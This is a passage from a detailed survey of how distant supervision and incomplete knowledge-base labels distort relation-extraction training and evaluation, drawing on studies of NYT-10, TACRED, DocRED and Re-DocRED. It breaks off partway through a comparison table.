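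A large collection of sentences can therefore contain far fewer independent labels. If the 2,000 "director at" sentences were about 40 pairs, with 50 sentences each, they would contain only 40 separate labels. The estimate of 0.25 would then be about as uncertain as one based on 40 independent sentences, and collecting more articles about the same well-known founders would hardly improve it.

Mintz and colleagues expected useful phrases to outweigh accidental ones as the amount of text grew. They were probably right about accidents like the Edict of Nantes, because such wording will either stay too rare to matter or appear with enough unlisted pairs to lose its weight. But founders do become managing directors, so "managing director at" will keep appearing with listed founders however much text is added.

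## What do trained extractors learn when a fact is true but unstated?

When a knowledge base lists a fact that the sentence doesn't state, training pushes an extractor to rely on whatever else in the input predicts the label, which may be wording that often accompanies the fact or the names or types of the entities. Extractors trained on human-written labels also rely on names and types, so wrong labels can't be the only cause of those shortcuts.

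### How "director of" became a sign of founding

The clearest example of the wording error comes from Riedel and colleagues' baseline system. The baseline treated every sentence about a listed pair as expressing the listed relation. Training gave a weight to each yes-or-no feature of the sentences, such as whether the words "a managing director of" stood between the two names.

The training program set the weights by repeatedly comparing two candidate answers for a pair, such as "founded" and "no relation", and checking which one agreed with Freebase. If the model scored the other answer higher, the program adjusted the weights to favor the features that supported Freebase's answer. For a listed founder such as McNamee, this raised the weight of every phrase in the bag, including the one that gives only his job.

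Many founders in the training articles had similar jobs, so the system gave phrases such as "director of" high weights as evidence of founding. When one of these phrases linked a new person to a new company, the system ranked the pair high on its list of founders.

Two annotators then checked the predictions. Of the 100 pairs that the baseline ranked highest for "founded", 45% were correct. Most of the mistakes came from phrases such as "director of", which showed only that the person worked for the company. This problem was hard to see in the baseline's overall precision, which was 87% over its top 1,000 predictions for all relations. A model that assumed only that at least one sentence per bag expresses the relation reached 72% on "founded".

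The system made these mistakes because it had learned a real pattern among founders and applied it to people who had founded nothing, not because it had memorised names. In every pair that the annotators checked, at least one entity was missing from Freebase, so the pair could not have had a positive label in training. The features also described words, grammar and entity types rather than names.

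The 45% comes from 100 predictions for one relation, so its margin of error is about ten percentage points. Riedel and colleagues did not publish the weights or count how many errors involved each phrase.

### Hiding the names, or everything else

Later extractors were neural networks, which can use the names as well as the wording. Han, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *More Data, More Relations, More Context and More Openness*, tested how much each contributes. They gave the networks the full sentence, the sentence with a special token in place of each name, or only the two names.

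| Dataset | Source of the labels | Measure | Full sentence | Names hidden | Names only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki80 | People | Accuracy | 0.861 | 0.734 | 0.763 |
| TACRED | People | F1 | 0.666 | 0.554 | 0.412 |
| NYT-10 | Freebase | AUC | 0.349 | 0.216 | 0.185 |
| Wiki-Distant | Wikidata | AUC | 0.222 | 0.145 | 0.173 |

F1 combines precision and recall in one number. AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision across the ranked list of predictions. The rows are hard to compare because the measures and networks differ. Han and colleagues used BERT, a language model pre-trained on a large amount of text, for the two human-labelled datasets. For the other two, they used an older convolutional network that gives some sentences in a bag more weight than others.

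A network given only the names kept much of the score achieved with both names and text. On Wiki-Distant, which Han and colleagues made by matching Wikipedia with Wikidata, it kept 78% of that score and did better than the network given the text without the names. On NYT-10 it kept 53%, slightly less than the network without the names.

The test labels in these two datasets also come from a knowledge base, so a high names-only score doesn't show that the network can identify what a sentence states. A network that did this accurately would lose points wherever a sentence doesn't state the listed fact.

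The Wiki80 result is more surprising, because people labelled the sentences. Random guessing among its 80 relations would be right about 1% of the time, but a model given only the names was right 76% of the time. The finding that names beat text is less certain. *Learning from Context or Names?* (Peng, Gao and colleagues, 2020) also tested BERT on Wiki80 and found the opposite, with an accuracy of 81.0% for the text without names and 78.1% for the names alone. The full sentence gave 91.3%. Several researchers worked on both papers, so the order probably depends on details of the training.

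Wiki80 also makes the task easier for a names-only classifier because it lacks a "no relation" option. Every sentence expresses one of the 80 relations, so the classifier only has to choose the most likely one for the pair. In TACRED, about 80% of the examples are labeled "no relation". A names-only classifier can guess which relation a sentence might state, but it has little evidence of whether the sentence states it. This may be why the names-only score on TACRED is well below the score for text.

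A names-only score shows how much information the names contain. It doesn't show how much of it a network uses when it also has the sentence, and some of that use is legitimate. Peng and colleagues looked into this on TACRED with BERT:

| Input | F1 on TACRED |
|---|---|
| Full sentence | 0.683 |
| Sentence with each name replaced by its type, such as "person" | 0.686 |
| Sentence with names and types hidden | 0.570 |
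| Names only | 0.466 |
| Types only | 0.277 |

Replacing the names with their types did not lower scores, so most of what the names added to the sentence was type information. A careful reader also uses types, for example to tell a city of residence from a country of residence. But extractors given only the names scored much higher than those given only the types, so particular names also predicted particular labels.

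Peng and colleagues then sampled the sentences that BERT got wrong only when it had neither names nor types. In 31% of them, even a person would struggle to identify the relation without the names, and another 27% became ambiguous. In the remaining 42%, the wording stated the relation clearly, as in a description of Jacinto Suarez as the "Nicaraguan deputy to the Central American Parliament", but the network still missed it. The network given the full sentence had got these right, presumably with help from the names.

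The balance between names and text also depends on the amount of training data. With only 1% of TACRED's training examples, or about 680 sentences, BERT scored 0.220 from the names alone and 0.167 from the text without them. With all the data, text was ahead by about ten points. Names may therefore be a particular problem for rare relations, which have few examples even in a large dataset.

### Shortcuts from labels that people wrote

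The TACRED results matter here because networks learned shortcuts even though their training labels came from crowd workers who read the sentences, not from a knowledge base. The workers made mistakes, and other researchers later had professional annotators correct the harder examples.

Some of these shortcuts come from chance patterns in the training data. Peng and colleagues describe a sentence about a woman who "was born in Washington state". BERT labelled Washington as her state of residence, probably because it appeared in the training set only with that relation. BERT also missed Bank of America's purchase of Countrywide Financial, after training on data in which every example with Bank of America had the label "no relation". Accurate training labels could still produce both errors.

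Other shortcuts come from the choice of which pairs to label. In *Exposing Shallow Heuristics of Relation Extraction Models with Challenge Data*, Rosenman, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give the example of a sentence saying that Ed was born in 1561, the son of John and his wife Mary. A classifier can correctly link Ed to 1561 using the rule that the sentence mentions a birth and the pair consists of a person and a year, but the same rule wrongly gives 1561 as the birth year of John and Mary.

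A classifier trained on TACRED rarely has to learn that a sentence can state a relation for one pair of entities and not for another. TACRED's creators favoured pairs that were likely to be related, and only 3.46% of its sentences have more than one distinct label.

To test for the rule, Rosenman and colleagues ran SpanBERT, a network trained on TACRED, over more than 10 million Wikipedia sentences. They looked for sentences in which it assigned the same relation to two different pairs of entities, since at least one of those answers was probably wrong. Two of the researchers hand-labelled 10,844 examples from 3,000 of these sentences. SpanBERT was right on 89.7% of the examples where the relation held, but on only 42.5% of those where it didn't.

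SpanBERT's own suspicious answers determined which sentences went into the test, so its score exaggerates the problem. But the problem isn't limited to SpanBERT. Three other networks trained on TACRED, none of them used in the selection, classified 63% to 65% of the negative examples correctly, compared with 70% to 84% of the positive ones.

When Rosenman and colleagues added half of their new examples to the training data and tested on the other half, SpanBERT's accuracy on negative examples rose from 41.6% to 83.4%, while its accuracy on positive examples fell by only about four points. The network could learn to check which person the birth year belonged to, but the original training data rarely required this check.

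In *How Fragile is Relation Extraction under Entity Replacements?*, Wang, Hooi and colleagues (2023) replaced the names of people and organisations in TACRED's test sentences with others of the same type and left the rest of each sentence unchanged. The new names came from a list of more than 900,000, most of them from Wikipedia. The F1 score of one leading network, LUKE, fell from 72.7% to 45.0%, and that of another, IRE, from 74.6% to 49.3%. In one sentence about a woman whose body was found in Oklahoma, LUKE correctly gave the state where she died when she was named Carol Daniels, but answered "no relation" when she was named Mao Weiming.

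These drops describe something close to a worst case. If the network still gave the right answer after a replacement, Wang and colleagues drew new names and tried again, up to 200 times. A single random replacement would presumably do less damage. Some replacements also made the sentence odd, as when a victim's mother became Matti Koistinen, a man's name in Finnish. (The paper gives LUKE's relative drop as 44%, but its own scores work out at 38%.)

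A version of IRE that used entity types instead of names scored almost the same on the original test (60.9%) and the altered one (61.3%). It scored 12 points higher than ordinary IRE on the altered sentences and about 14 points lower on the originals. Anyone choosing between the two by their TACRED scores would therefore pick the one that depends more on names.

Newer language models can also be sensitive to names, but not on every dataset. *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models* (2026) examines models that receive the task in a prompt. Changing the entities made a statistically significant difference to the models' results on FewRel but little or none on TekGen, though both datasets were built from Wikidata.

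### Training on one dataset and testing on another

If an extractor has learned how people express a relation, it should also work on text from another source. Arzt, Hanbury and colleagues (2025) tested this with three datasets in *Relation Extraction or Pattern Matching?*. NYT is the New York Times data with labels from Freebase. TACRED-RE, the corrected version of TACRED, is mostly news. Biographical is a set of Wikipedia sentences with labels from Wikidata and another database of famous people.

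They kept only relations about people's lives, such as birthplace and children, and removed negative examples until about half of each dataset was negative. They trained two language models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and the much smaller DeBERTa, on NYT or TACRED-RE and tested each on all three datasets. They also tested LLaMA without training, with only five labelled examples in the prompt. The scores are macro F1, which averages the F1 of each relation, so rare relations count as much as common ones.

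| Model | Source of training data or examples | Same dataset | The other news dataset | Biographical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, trained | NYT | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| LLaMA, trained | TACRED-RE | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| DeBERTa, trained | NYT | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| DeBERTa, trained | TACRED-RE | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| LLaMA, five examples | NYT | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| LLaMA, five examples | TACRED-RE | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.51 |

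The models trained on NYT scored higher on that dataset but lower on others. Training LLaMA on NYT made it worse at finding the relations that annotators had marked in TACRED-RE, where it scored 0.58 with no examples. On Biographical, the training raised its score slightly, from 0.24 to 0.30, but five NYT examples in the prompt helped much more. Arzt and colleagues suggest that LLaMA, the larger model, fitted the errors in the NYT labels more closely than DeBERTa did, and that a few examples gave it less opportunity to do so.

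The NYT-trained LLaMA chose "None" far too often, although false positive labels might be expected to make an extractor find too many relations. On Biographical it found 14% of the labelled birthplaces, compared with 75% for the version trained on TACRED-RE. Arzt and colleagues blame contradictory labels. One NYT sentence says that Henryk Tomaszewski died at his home in Warsaw, but is labelled "place of birth". If sentences about deaths, visits and jobs all have this label, the words "born in" become a much weaker sign of it. Facts missing from Freebase could have the same effect, because sentences that do state a birthplace would be labelled "None".

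### Could something else explain the gap?

Arzt and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how the datasets were labelled. But nobody labelled the same sentences both ways for this experiment, and NYT and TACRED-RE also differ in other respects.

Subject matter is unlikely to explain why models trained on NYT transferred less well. NYT and TACRED-RE are both largely news, and TACRED-RE includes some New York Times text. NYT also shares more vocabulary with Biographical than TACRED-RE does, yet models trained on NYT did worse on Biographical than models trained on TACRED-RE. Sentence structure may have played some part. About 17% of the first entities in TACRED-RE are pronouns, while almost all of those in NYT are names, and the two entities are typically further apart in TACRED-RE. A model trained on NYT therefore gets less practice with pronouns and widely separated entities.

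Dataset size could also matter, since the TACRED-RE selection had 26,993 examples and the NYT selection 10,136. But the NYT-trained model did so badly on birthplaces, and NYT had more examples of those, 437 against 229. *Looking Beyond Label Noise* (2019) emphasises a different problem in distant supervision, that relations may be more or less common in the training data than in the test data. This would favour NYT for birthplaces, which made up about 4% of its examples, under 1% of those in TACRED-RE and 14% of those in Biographical.

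Differences in what counts as a relation are harder to rule out. Bassignana and Plank (2022), in *What Do You Mean by Relation Extraction?*, compared two scientific datasets with much of the same text and found that differences in annotation explained large drops in performance from one to the other, while differences in scientific subfield had only a limited effect. This supports the emphasis on labels, but annotators can follow different rules without any of them being wrong. In TACRED-RE, a sentence about a man sent to Cuba as a spy has the label "place lived". The NYT-trained model predicted "None", which is a reasonable reading but counts as an error.

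TACRED-RE also has separate categories for city, state and country of birth, which Arzt and colleagues merged for the comparison. The TACRED-RE models were trained on 26 categories and the NYT models on seven. When the researchers trained LLaMA only on the relations that both datasets share, the transfer scores hardly changed. They were 0.45 from NYT to TACRED-RE and 0.58 in the other direction.

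Macro F1 makes the gap look larger. On Biographical, it gives a quarter of the weight to "children", a label on only 136 of the 20,000 examples. About a tenth of those went into the test set, and the NYT-trained LLaMA found none of them. Without this relation, the gap between the two versions of LLaMA shrinks from 0.39 to about 0.32. With micro F1, which counts every example equally, the gap is 0.22. Between the two news datasets, micro F1 is nearly the same in both directions, at 0.74 from NYT to TACRED-RE and 0.78 from TACRED-RE to NYT, largely because "None" is so common. Arzt and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the difference could be due to chance, although DeBERTa shows the same pattern.

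The birthplace results give stronger evidence that the labels matter. The LLaMA trained on TACRED-RE found 75% of the labelled birthplaces in Biographical but only 2% of those in NYT. Even a perfect reader would miss most of the NYT ones, because the annotators of NYT-H judged that about 91% of the birthplace labels in the New York Times data had no support in the sentence. The LLaMA trained on NYT matched 46% of the NYT birthplace labels, and 88% of its birthplace predictions agreed with Freebase. Unless the selection kept unusually good labels, many of these matches must be on sentences that don't mention a birth. The selection left out sentences with more than one relation, so the 91% may not apply to it exactly.

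LLaMA trained on Biographical behaved in the same way. One NYT sentence describes Arne Duncan as the chief executive of Chicago's public schools. The model predicted that Chicago was his birthplace, which matches Freebase, although the sentence doesn't mention his birth. LLaMA trained on TACRED-RE predicted "no relation". On the relations that all three datasets share, the Biographical model scored 0.65 on NYT and the TACRED-RE model scored 0.55. Arzt and colleagues attribute this difference to the similar way Biographical and NYT were labeled.

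In this example, the model may have learned that officials often work in the city where they were born, or it may have learned to answer from information about Duncan already stored in LLaMA. *Manual Evaluation Matters* (2021) suggests that stored knowledge of this kind may cause false positives in pre-trained models. Arzt and colleagues left the names visible in all their tests, so their results cannot separate the two explanations.

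## What happens when the knowledge base lacks the fact?

When a knowledge base omits a fact, distant supervision usually turns every sentence that states the fact into a negative example. Training then penalises the extractor for finding a relation that the text expresses. Knowledge bases tend to cover famous people and common relations first, so an extractor trained on their labels misses more of what a text says about lesser-known people and rarer relations.

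### From a gap to a negative label

In *Improving distant supervision using inference learning*, Roller, Agirre and colleagues (2015) use the term "closed-world assumption" for treating pairs missing from the knowledge base as unrelated. For example, if a database of drugs and the diseases they may treat lacks a drug's newest use, article sentences that report this use are labeled as negative training examples.

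The extractor then learns too narrow a version of the relation, which lowers its recall, the share of true relations that it finds. If the omissions were unrelated to the wording and the entities, a lower threshold would make up for them, as it does for errors that occur at a constant rate. To find out whether the omissions are related to either, someone has to read whole documents without looking at the knowledge base first.

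### Ninety-six documents labelled from scratch

DocRED consists of 5,053 Wikipedia documents, labelled with 96 relations that may span several sentences. The average document names 19.5 entities, which makes about 360 ordered pairs per document and 1.8 million in the whole collection. A program suggested relations, most from Wikidata and the rest from an existing extractor. Annotators removed the wrong ones and added any that were missing, but they were not asked to check every pair.

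Wikidata supplied an average of 19.9 suggestions per document, and the annotators kept 57.2% of them, or about 11.4. The finished dataset has 12.5 relation instances per document, so roughly nine in ten came from Wikidata.

Huang, Hao and colleagues (2022), in *Does Recommend-Revise Produce Reliable Annotations?*, tested how well DocRED's annotators had added relations that the suggestions missed. They picked 96 documents at random from DocRED's validation set and gave each one to two experts, who checked every entity pair against the text without seeing any suggestions, taking about half an hour per document. The experts' agreement had a kappa of 0.68, and they settled their disagreements by discussion. Huang and colleagues then added any relation that DocRED listed but the experts had not marked, assuming that DocRED's positive labels were correct.

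| Labels for the 96 documents | Relation instances | Popular relations | Other relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions that the annotators kept | 1,167 | 659 | 508 |
| DocRED after revision | 1,214 | 676 | 538 |
| Labelled from scratch | 3,308 | 1,615 | 1,693 |

The suggestions missed 2,141 relation instances, and the annotators added 47 of them, about one for every two documents. DocRED therefore had only 37% of the relations in these documents. (The paper's introduction says that 95.7% of the missing instances stayed missing, but its own table works out at 97.8%.)

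Huang and colleagues acknowledged that the new labels might contain errors. But even if a fifth of the 2,094 instances missing from DocRED were mistakes, DocRED would still have only about 42% of the real instances.

Huang and colleagues called a relation popular if it was among the 100 most used properties in Wikidata, as 25 of DocRED's 96 relations were. After revision, DocRED had 42% of the instances of popular relations and 32% of the others. They measured an entity's popularity by counting the Wikidata relation instances it appeared in. For the suggestions that annotators kept, the more popular entity in a pair averaged 294 instances and the less popular one averaged 85. For the relations that the suggestions missed, the averages were 251 and 58. These counts are rough because the researchers matched entities to Wikidata by name and took the highest count when several items shared a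 name.

The bias is real but smaller than the overall shortage, since DocRED also lacks more than half of the instances of popular relations.

The document about the actor Michael Imperioli shows both problems. Huang and colleagues counted 18 relations connected with him, and DocRED lacks nine of them. DocRED lists him as a cast member of *The Sopranos* and *Law & Order*, but not of *Detroit 1-8-7* or *Mad Dogs*, although the text mentions his part in all four in much the same way. The first two series have about 200 links each in Wikidata, and the other two have fewer than 50. An extractor can't fit these labels from what the document says about his roles, so it would have to use something else that differs between the series, such as their names.

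Less popular relations are missing more often, even between the same entities. DocRED records that a detective played by Imperioli is "present in" *Law & Order*, but not that *Law & Order* has him among its "characters", which is the same fact in reverse. Wikidata has 82,250 "present in" links and 19,057 "characters" links.

### Why reviewers confirmed more than they added

To check a suggestion, an annotator looks for evidence about one pair of entities. To find a missing relation, the annotator might have to go through all 360 pairs, which is the work the suggestions were supposed to save. Huang and colleagues argue that annotators therefore had to choose between doing the job properly, which lost the benefit of the scheme, and relying on the suggestions. They argue that this was especially a problem because such workers are usually paid by the item or by estimated hours.

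The few relations that annotators added support this account. In more than 70% of them, the first entity appears within the first three sentences, while the missing relations as a whole are spread almost evenly through the documents. About 45% of the added relations link two names in the same sentence, compared with around 20% of all the missing relations. The only one added for Imperioli links a character, Louis Fitch, to the ABC network, and both names are in one sentence.

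Huang and colleagues go further and say that annotators were "pretending" to supplement the labels with as little effort as possible, but the evidence doesn't establish that. People who tried hard but read quickly would also notice the easy cases first, and the pattern is based on 47 additions. Another possibility is anchoring, in which a person who sees a suggested answer stays close to it. Someone given a list of a dozen plausible relations may conclude that it is nearly complete. To separate these explanations, similar annotators would need to label the same documents with and without suggestions. The relabelling also differed in other ways, since its annotators were experts who were explicitly told to check every pair.

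### What extractors learned from the gaps

Huang and colleagues trained five extractors on DocRED and scored them on the 96 documents, first against DocRED's labels and then against the new labels. All figures are percentages.

| Extractor | Precision, DocRED labels | Recall, DocRED labels | Precision, new labels | Recall, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 50.2 | 46.7 | 66.6 | 22.8 |
| GAIN | 60.0 | 56.8 | 81.1 | 28.1 |
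| ATLOP | 66.3 | 59.1 | 90.3 | 29.5 |
| SSAN | 63.1 | 61.3 | 84.5 | 30.1 |
| DocuNet | 66.9 | 59.9 | 89.1 | 29.3 |

ATLOP was one of the strongest extractors for DocRED at the time. About a third of its predictions counted as wrong under DocRED's labels, but fewer than one in ten did under the new labels. Roughly 70% of its apparent mistakes were therefore relations that the text expressed but DocRED's labels omitted.

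ATLOP's predictions didn't get worse, and much of the fall in its recall comes from dividing by 3,308 relations instead of 1,214. But the percentages imply that ATLOP found about 720 (59%) of the 1,214 relations that DocRED lists and only about 260 (12%) of the 2,094 that it lacks. An extractor that had learned to rely only on the text would have done about equally well on both groups, unless the missing relations were much harder to find. Some of them probably were, since four in five link names that never appear in the same sentence.

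Popularity mattered here too. All five extractors were almost twice as likely to find instances of popular relations as instances of unpopular ones, and recall rose with the popularity of the entities. Better extractors were no less biased. The gap in recall between popular and unpopular relations was 12.9 percentage points for ATLOP and 12.5 for the BiLSTM, a much simpler network.

### Are the false negative labels to blame?

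Extractors might do badly on obscure relations just because they have seen few examples of them. To test whether the false negative labels were responsible, Huang and colleagues trained GAIN in two ways. One version treated every unlisted pair as a negative example. The other used as negatives only the suggestions that annotators had rejected, so a person had checked each one.

With the checked negatives, unpopular relations made up a larger share of GAIN's correct predictions, closer to their share in the relabelled documents. Recall also rose much less steeply with entity popularity. Both versions had the same positive examples, so the difference must come from the negatives and not from a shortage of positive examples for unpopular relations.

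The test is weaker evidence that the *wrong* negatives caused the damage, because the two sets of negatives differ in other ways. A document has about nine rejected Wikidata suggestions but well over 300 unlisted pairs, and an extractor trained with so few negatives will predict more relations of every kind. Rejected suggestions also come mainly from Wikidata, so they probably involve well-known entities and common relations. Using only these as negatives could make an extractor less likely to predict popular answers, whether or not the other labels were wrong. Huang and colleagues gave results only for GAIN and did not report how many false relations it predicted after the change.

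Roller and colleagues made a fairer comparison on medical abstracts by removing the same number of negatives from two training sets. They removed random negatives from one set and, from the other, unlisted pairs that other facts in the database connect. For example, if a gene encodes a protein and plays a role in some process, the protein is probably involved in that process, even if the database doesn't list that pair. Medical experts labelled 400 test examples for each of two relations.

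| Negatives removed | "May treat": precision | "May treat": recall | "May prevent": precision | "May prevent": recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 47.5% | 54.2% | 21.7% |
| Random ones | 43.2% | 50.4% | 53.6% | 25.0% |
| Suspicious ones | 41.1% | 67.6% | 39.7% | 38.3% |

Removing random negatives raised recall by about three points, while removing suspicious ones raised it by 17 to 20, so which negatives were in the training data mattered much more than how many there were. Precision fell only slightly for "may treat" but by more than 14 points for "may prevent", presumably because some of the suspicious pairs really were unrelated and removing them took useful negative examples away from the extractor.

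### Putting the missing relations back

In *Revisiting DocRED*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2022) added missing relations to 4,053 DocRED documents. The resulting dataset, Re-DocRED, has 34.7 triples per evaluation document, up from 12.3 in DocRED.

Re-DocRED's annotators, like DocRED's, worked from suggestions. *Re2-DocRED* (Heng, Tong and Wong, 2026) reports that Re-DocRED's suggestions came from three extractors, including ATLOP and DocuNet, and that the annotators kept all of DocRED's original labels. ATLOP and DocuNet are among the extractors that Huang and colleagues had found to favour popular relations when trained on DocRED. Heng and colleagues cite other researchers' earlier objection that Re-DocRED inherited DocRED's distribution of relations and so covers rare ones poorly.

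Re-DocRED's training documents also appear to be less completely labelled than its test documents. *Relation as a Prior* (2025) reports an average of 28.1 triples per training document and 34.9 per test document, although both average about 19.5 entities. In the original DocRED, training and development documents had almost equal numbers of triples.

### Treating unlisted pairs as unlabelled

Relabelling takes a lot of work, so other researchers have changed how the extractor learns from the existing labels. Positive-unlabelled learning treats listed pairs as positive examples and unlisted pairs as a mix of positives and negatives in unknown proportions. The method estimates the average penalty on true negatives without identifying any of them.

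Take one relation, and consider the penalty an extractor would pay on each pair if the right answer were "no". Let P be the average of this penalty over pairs that express the relation, N the average over pairs that don't, and U the average over unlisted pairs. If a share u of the unlisted pairs do express the relation, then

U = uP + (1 − u)N, and so N = (U − uP) / (1 − u).

The training program can calculate U from the unlisted pairs and estimate P from the listed ones. Given a value for u, it can then estimate N and use that estimate in place of the penalty on labelled negatives. Setting u to 0 gives ordinary training, which treats every unlisted pair as a negative.

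The usual version of the method assumes that unlisted pairs are a fair sample of all pairs, so it sets u, the share of unlisted pairs that express the relation, to the relation's overall frequency. In *A Unified Positive-Unlabeled Learning Framework for Document-Level Relation Extraction*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2022) point out that this assumption fails in DocRED, where annotation has already removed many positives from the unlisted pairs, especially for common relations. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 pairs express a relation. If the dataset lists 10 of them, u is 20/990, or about 2%, which is close to the overall 3%. If it lists 25, u is 5/975, or about 0.5%, and assuming 3% would make the extractor predict the relation far too often. They therefore calculate u separately for each relation, from its estimated frequency and the share of pairs already labelled.

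They trained ATLOP on DocRED's original labels and tested it on Re-DocRED. The last three rows use a new loss function they designed for ATLOP.

| Training method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ATLOP | 94.8 | 29.7 | 45.2 |
| New loss, unlisted pairs as negatives | 87.5 | 41.6 | 56.4 |
| New loss, usual positive-unlabelled method | 66.4 | 52.7 | 58.8 |
| New loss, u adjusted for each relation | 74.2 | 49.7 | 59.5 |

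The full system gained 14 points of F1, but 11 of these came with the new loss, when unlisted pairs still counted as negatives. Treating those pairs as unlabelled added about three more, mainly by raising recall, though precision fell. The adjustment to u recovered some of the lost precision. *A Positive-Unlabeled Metric Learning Framework for Document-Level Relation Extraction with Incomplete Labeling* (2023) describes a later method of the same kind, which improved F1 by a further 4 to 10 points when labels were incomplete.

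The formula still assumes that the listed and missing examples of a relation are alike, because it estimates P from listed pairs. DocRED violates this assumption. Using a separate u for each relation accounts for the poorer coverage of rare relations, but not for that of obscure entities within a relation, such as the missing cast member of *Mad Dogs*.

### The corrected data in 2025 and 2026

Re-DocRED has become a standard benchmark but has not fully replaced DocRED. *GLiDRE* (2025) uses Re-DocRED as the main English test for a small extractor and cites DocRED's high false negative rate. *Relation as a Prior* presents a method based on language models, and *DOREMI* (2026) aims to improve the extraction of rare relations. Both papers report results on both versions.

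Re-DocRED still has gaps and some errors. Menotti, Marchesin and Silvello (2026), in *Ontology-Driven Structural Regularization for Document-Level Relation Extraction*, checked the labels for logical consistency. For example, a document with a label for one place being the capital of another should also have a label for the second having the first as its capital. Such reverse relations were missing in 64% of cases in DocRED's training set and in 8% to 9% in Re-DocRED. Just under 1% of Re-DocRED's triples had an entity of an impossible type, such as a date as a place of death, and a few triples contradicted each other.

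Heng and colleagues found much larger gaps in Re-DocRED. Rules for reverse relations and for relations that go together alone added 28% to 29% more triples to each part of the dataset. For the test documents, they started from a version that other researchers had extended, used language models to propose further relations, and kept only those that all five human annotators accepted. With the rules applied as well, the number of test triples rose from 19,526 to 29,268. AutoRE, an extractor trained on Re-DocRED, had a recall of 48.3% on Re-DocRED's own test set and 29.8% on the fullest one. Retraining it on the expanded labels raised its recall on the fullest set to 39.9%.

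Not all of these additions correct omissions like Imperioli's missing roles. The relations that annotators confirmed increased the test set by about 11% before Heng and colleagues applied the rules. The rules alone multiplied the number of "location" triples by five and "point in time" triples by eleven, which looks more like a broader convention about what to list than a correction of what readers had overlooked. The expanded training labels come entirely from the rules, so part of AutoRE's improvement may come from learning to apply the same rules that helped build the test.

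Gaps in the labels can also change which method seems best. Sun (2026), in *When Does Consistency Pay Off?*, gave 998 DocRED documents to GPT-5.2 and scored the same predictions against DocRED's and Re-DocRED's labels. Under DocRED's labels, the best method was Self-Refine, in which the model reviews and revises its own answer. Its F1 was 0.329, against 0.294 for a method in which a program tells the model which logically implied relations it has left out. Under Re-DocRED's labels, Self-Refine fell to 0.272 and the other method came first with 0.296. Of the 6,942 predictions that Self-Refine deleted, 14% were true relations according to DocRED's labels and 31% according to Re-DocRED's.

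Sun then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning, with a reward based mostly on agreement with DocRED's labels. The training raised the model's F1 on DocRED by 0.025 and cut its predictions by 18%. About a fifth of the predictions it stopped making were true relations that DocRED lacked, and the improvement disappeared under Re-DocRED's labels. On DWIE, a dataset with nearly complete labels, the same kind of training cut predictions by only 1.7% and raised both precision and recall.

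## What did testing against the knowledge base hide?

Researchers often tested their extractors with labels from the same knowledge base that had labelled the training data. Such a test counts a prediction as correct if the knowledge base lists the fact, even when no sentence states it, and as wrong if the fact is missing, even when a sentence states it. When people judged the predictions by reading the test sentences instead, some extractors ranked differently.

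### A test with the same errors as the training data

This kind of test is called held-out evaluation. Mintz and colleagues set aside half of their 1.8 million Freebase facts, trained their system on the other half, and checked its predictions against the held-out half. They knew a correct prediction would count as a mistake if Freebase lacked the fact. They described the result as a "rough measure of precision" that cost little and was useful for choosing the system's settings.

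An extractor that has only memorised the training pairs will do badly in held-out evaluation, because the test facts are different. But held-out evaluation can't reveal a misleading pattern that runs through the whole database, as in the earlier invented example of "director at" and "launched". If the test pairs follow the same pattern, an extractor that ranks "director at" above "launched" will score higher than one that ranks them correctly, and a larger test set would only make this more certain.

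Mintz and colleagues also used human judges, paid workers who marked whether the relation "indeed holds" between the two entities. This tests W, the fact in the world, rather than S, what the sentence expresses. The system's precision of 67.6% is therefore the share of its predictions that the workers considered true, whether or not the text supported them.

Riedel and colleagues ran both kinds of test and found much higher precision when people judged the predictions. They concluded that many apparent mistakes in the held-out test were true facts missing from Freebase. This is probably right, but the two tests used different entity pairs. The held-out test covered only pairs with both entities in Freebase, while the annotators judged only pairs with at least one entity missing from Freebase. Some of the difference in precision could come from the pairs rather than the labels.

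### Four readers for every sentence

Most later studies skipped the human check because it was expensive, and the rest usually checked only a small sample of predictions. In *Manual Evaluation Matters*, Gao, Han and colleagues created a human-labelled test that others could reuse. They started with NYT10, removed duplicate sentences, and merged or dropped relations to reduce the original 53 categories to 25.

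Gao and colleagues then took every test sentence with a positive Freebase label and added 5,000 sentences labelled "no relation". Four annotators read each sentence and marked any relations it expressed, without seeing the Freebase label or a model's prediction. A relation counted if more than half of the annotators chose it, and the researchers settled conflicts themselves. Unlike the yes-or-no questions behind NYT-H, this design let annotators mark relations that Freebase had not assigned, and the researchers found that many sentences expressed one.

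The finished test has 9,744 sentences about 5,174 entity pairs. The annotators found 3,899 facts in them, counting a relation once for each pair if at least one of the pair's sentences expressed it. Measured against these facts, the Freebase labels had a precision of 69.1% and a recall of 33.9%, so about three in ten labels had no sentence to support them, and two thirds of the facts in the text had no label. Only 47.1% of the entity pairs had correct labels.

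The last figure, the share of correctly labelled pairs, would probably be much higher over the full test set. Gao and colleagues chose the 5,000 "no relation" sentences that a BERT model scored as most likely to express a relation, so this group probably contains far more missing labels than a random sample would. About 96% of the sentences in the full test set are labelled "no relation", and most of those labels are probably right. The selection doesn't affect the precision figure, because the annotators read every sentence with a positive label. Recall over the full test set could only be the same or lower, since any further relations in the unread sentences would also be ones that Freebase had missed.

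By these numbers, a perfect extractor, one that reported exactly the 3,899 facts the annotators found, would get an F1 of about 45% in the held-out test. Only 33.9% of its predictions would match a Freebase label, and it would find 69.1% of the facts Freebase lists. A BERT model trained on Freebase labels scored 51.6%.

The comparison slightly favors BERT. Its score comes from the best cut-off in its ranked list of predictions, so it can leave out facts that Freebase is less likely to list, while the imaginary perfect reader reports everything. Even so, an extractor that made no mistakes about the text could score lower than one that had learned from the database's errors.

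### Which extractors changed places

Gao and colleagues tested several well-known extractors on both sets of labels. PCNN is a convolutional network, used here with a mechanism that weights some sentences in a bag more than others. RL-DSRE uses reinforcement learning to remove doubtful training examples. BGWA weights individual words as well as sentences, and RESIDE adds outside information, such as alternative names for relations. The table gives each system's AUC as a percentage, with the human labels combined for each pair.

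| Extractor | AUC, Freebase labels | AUC, human labels |
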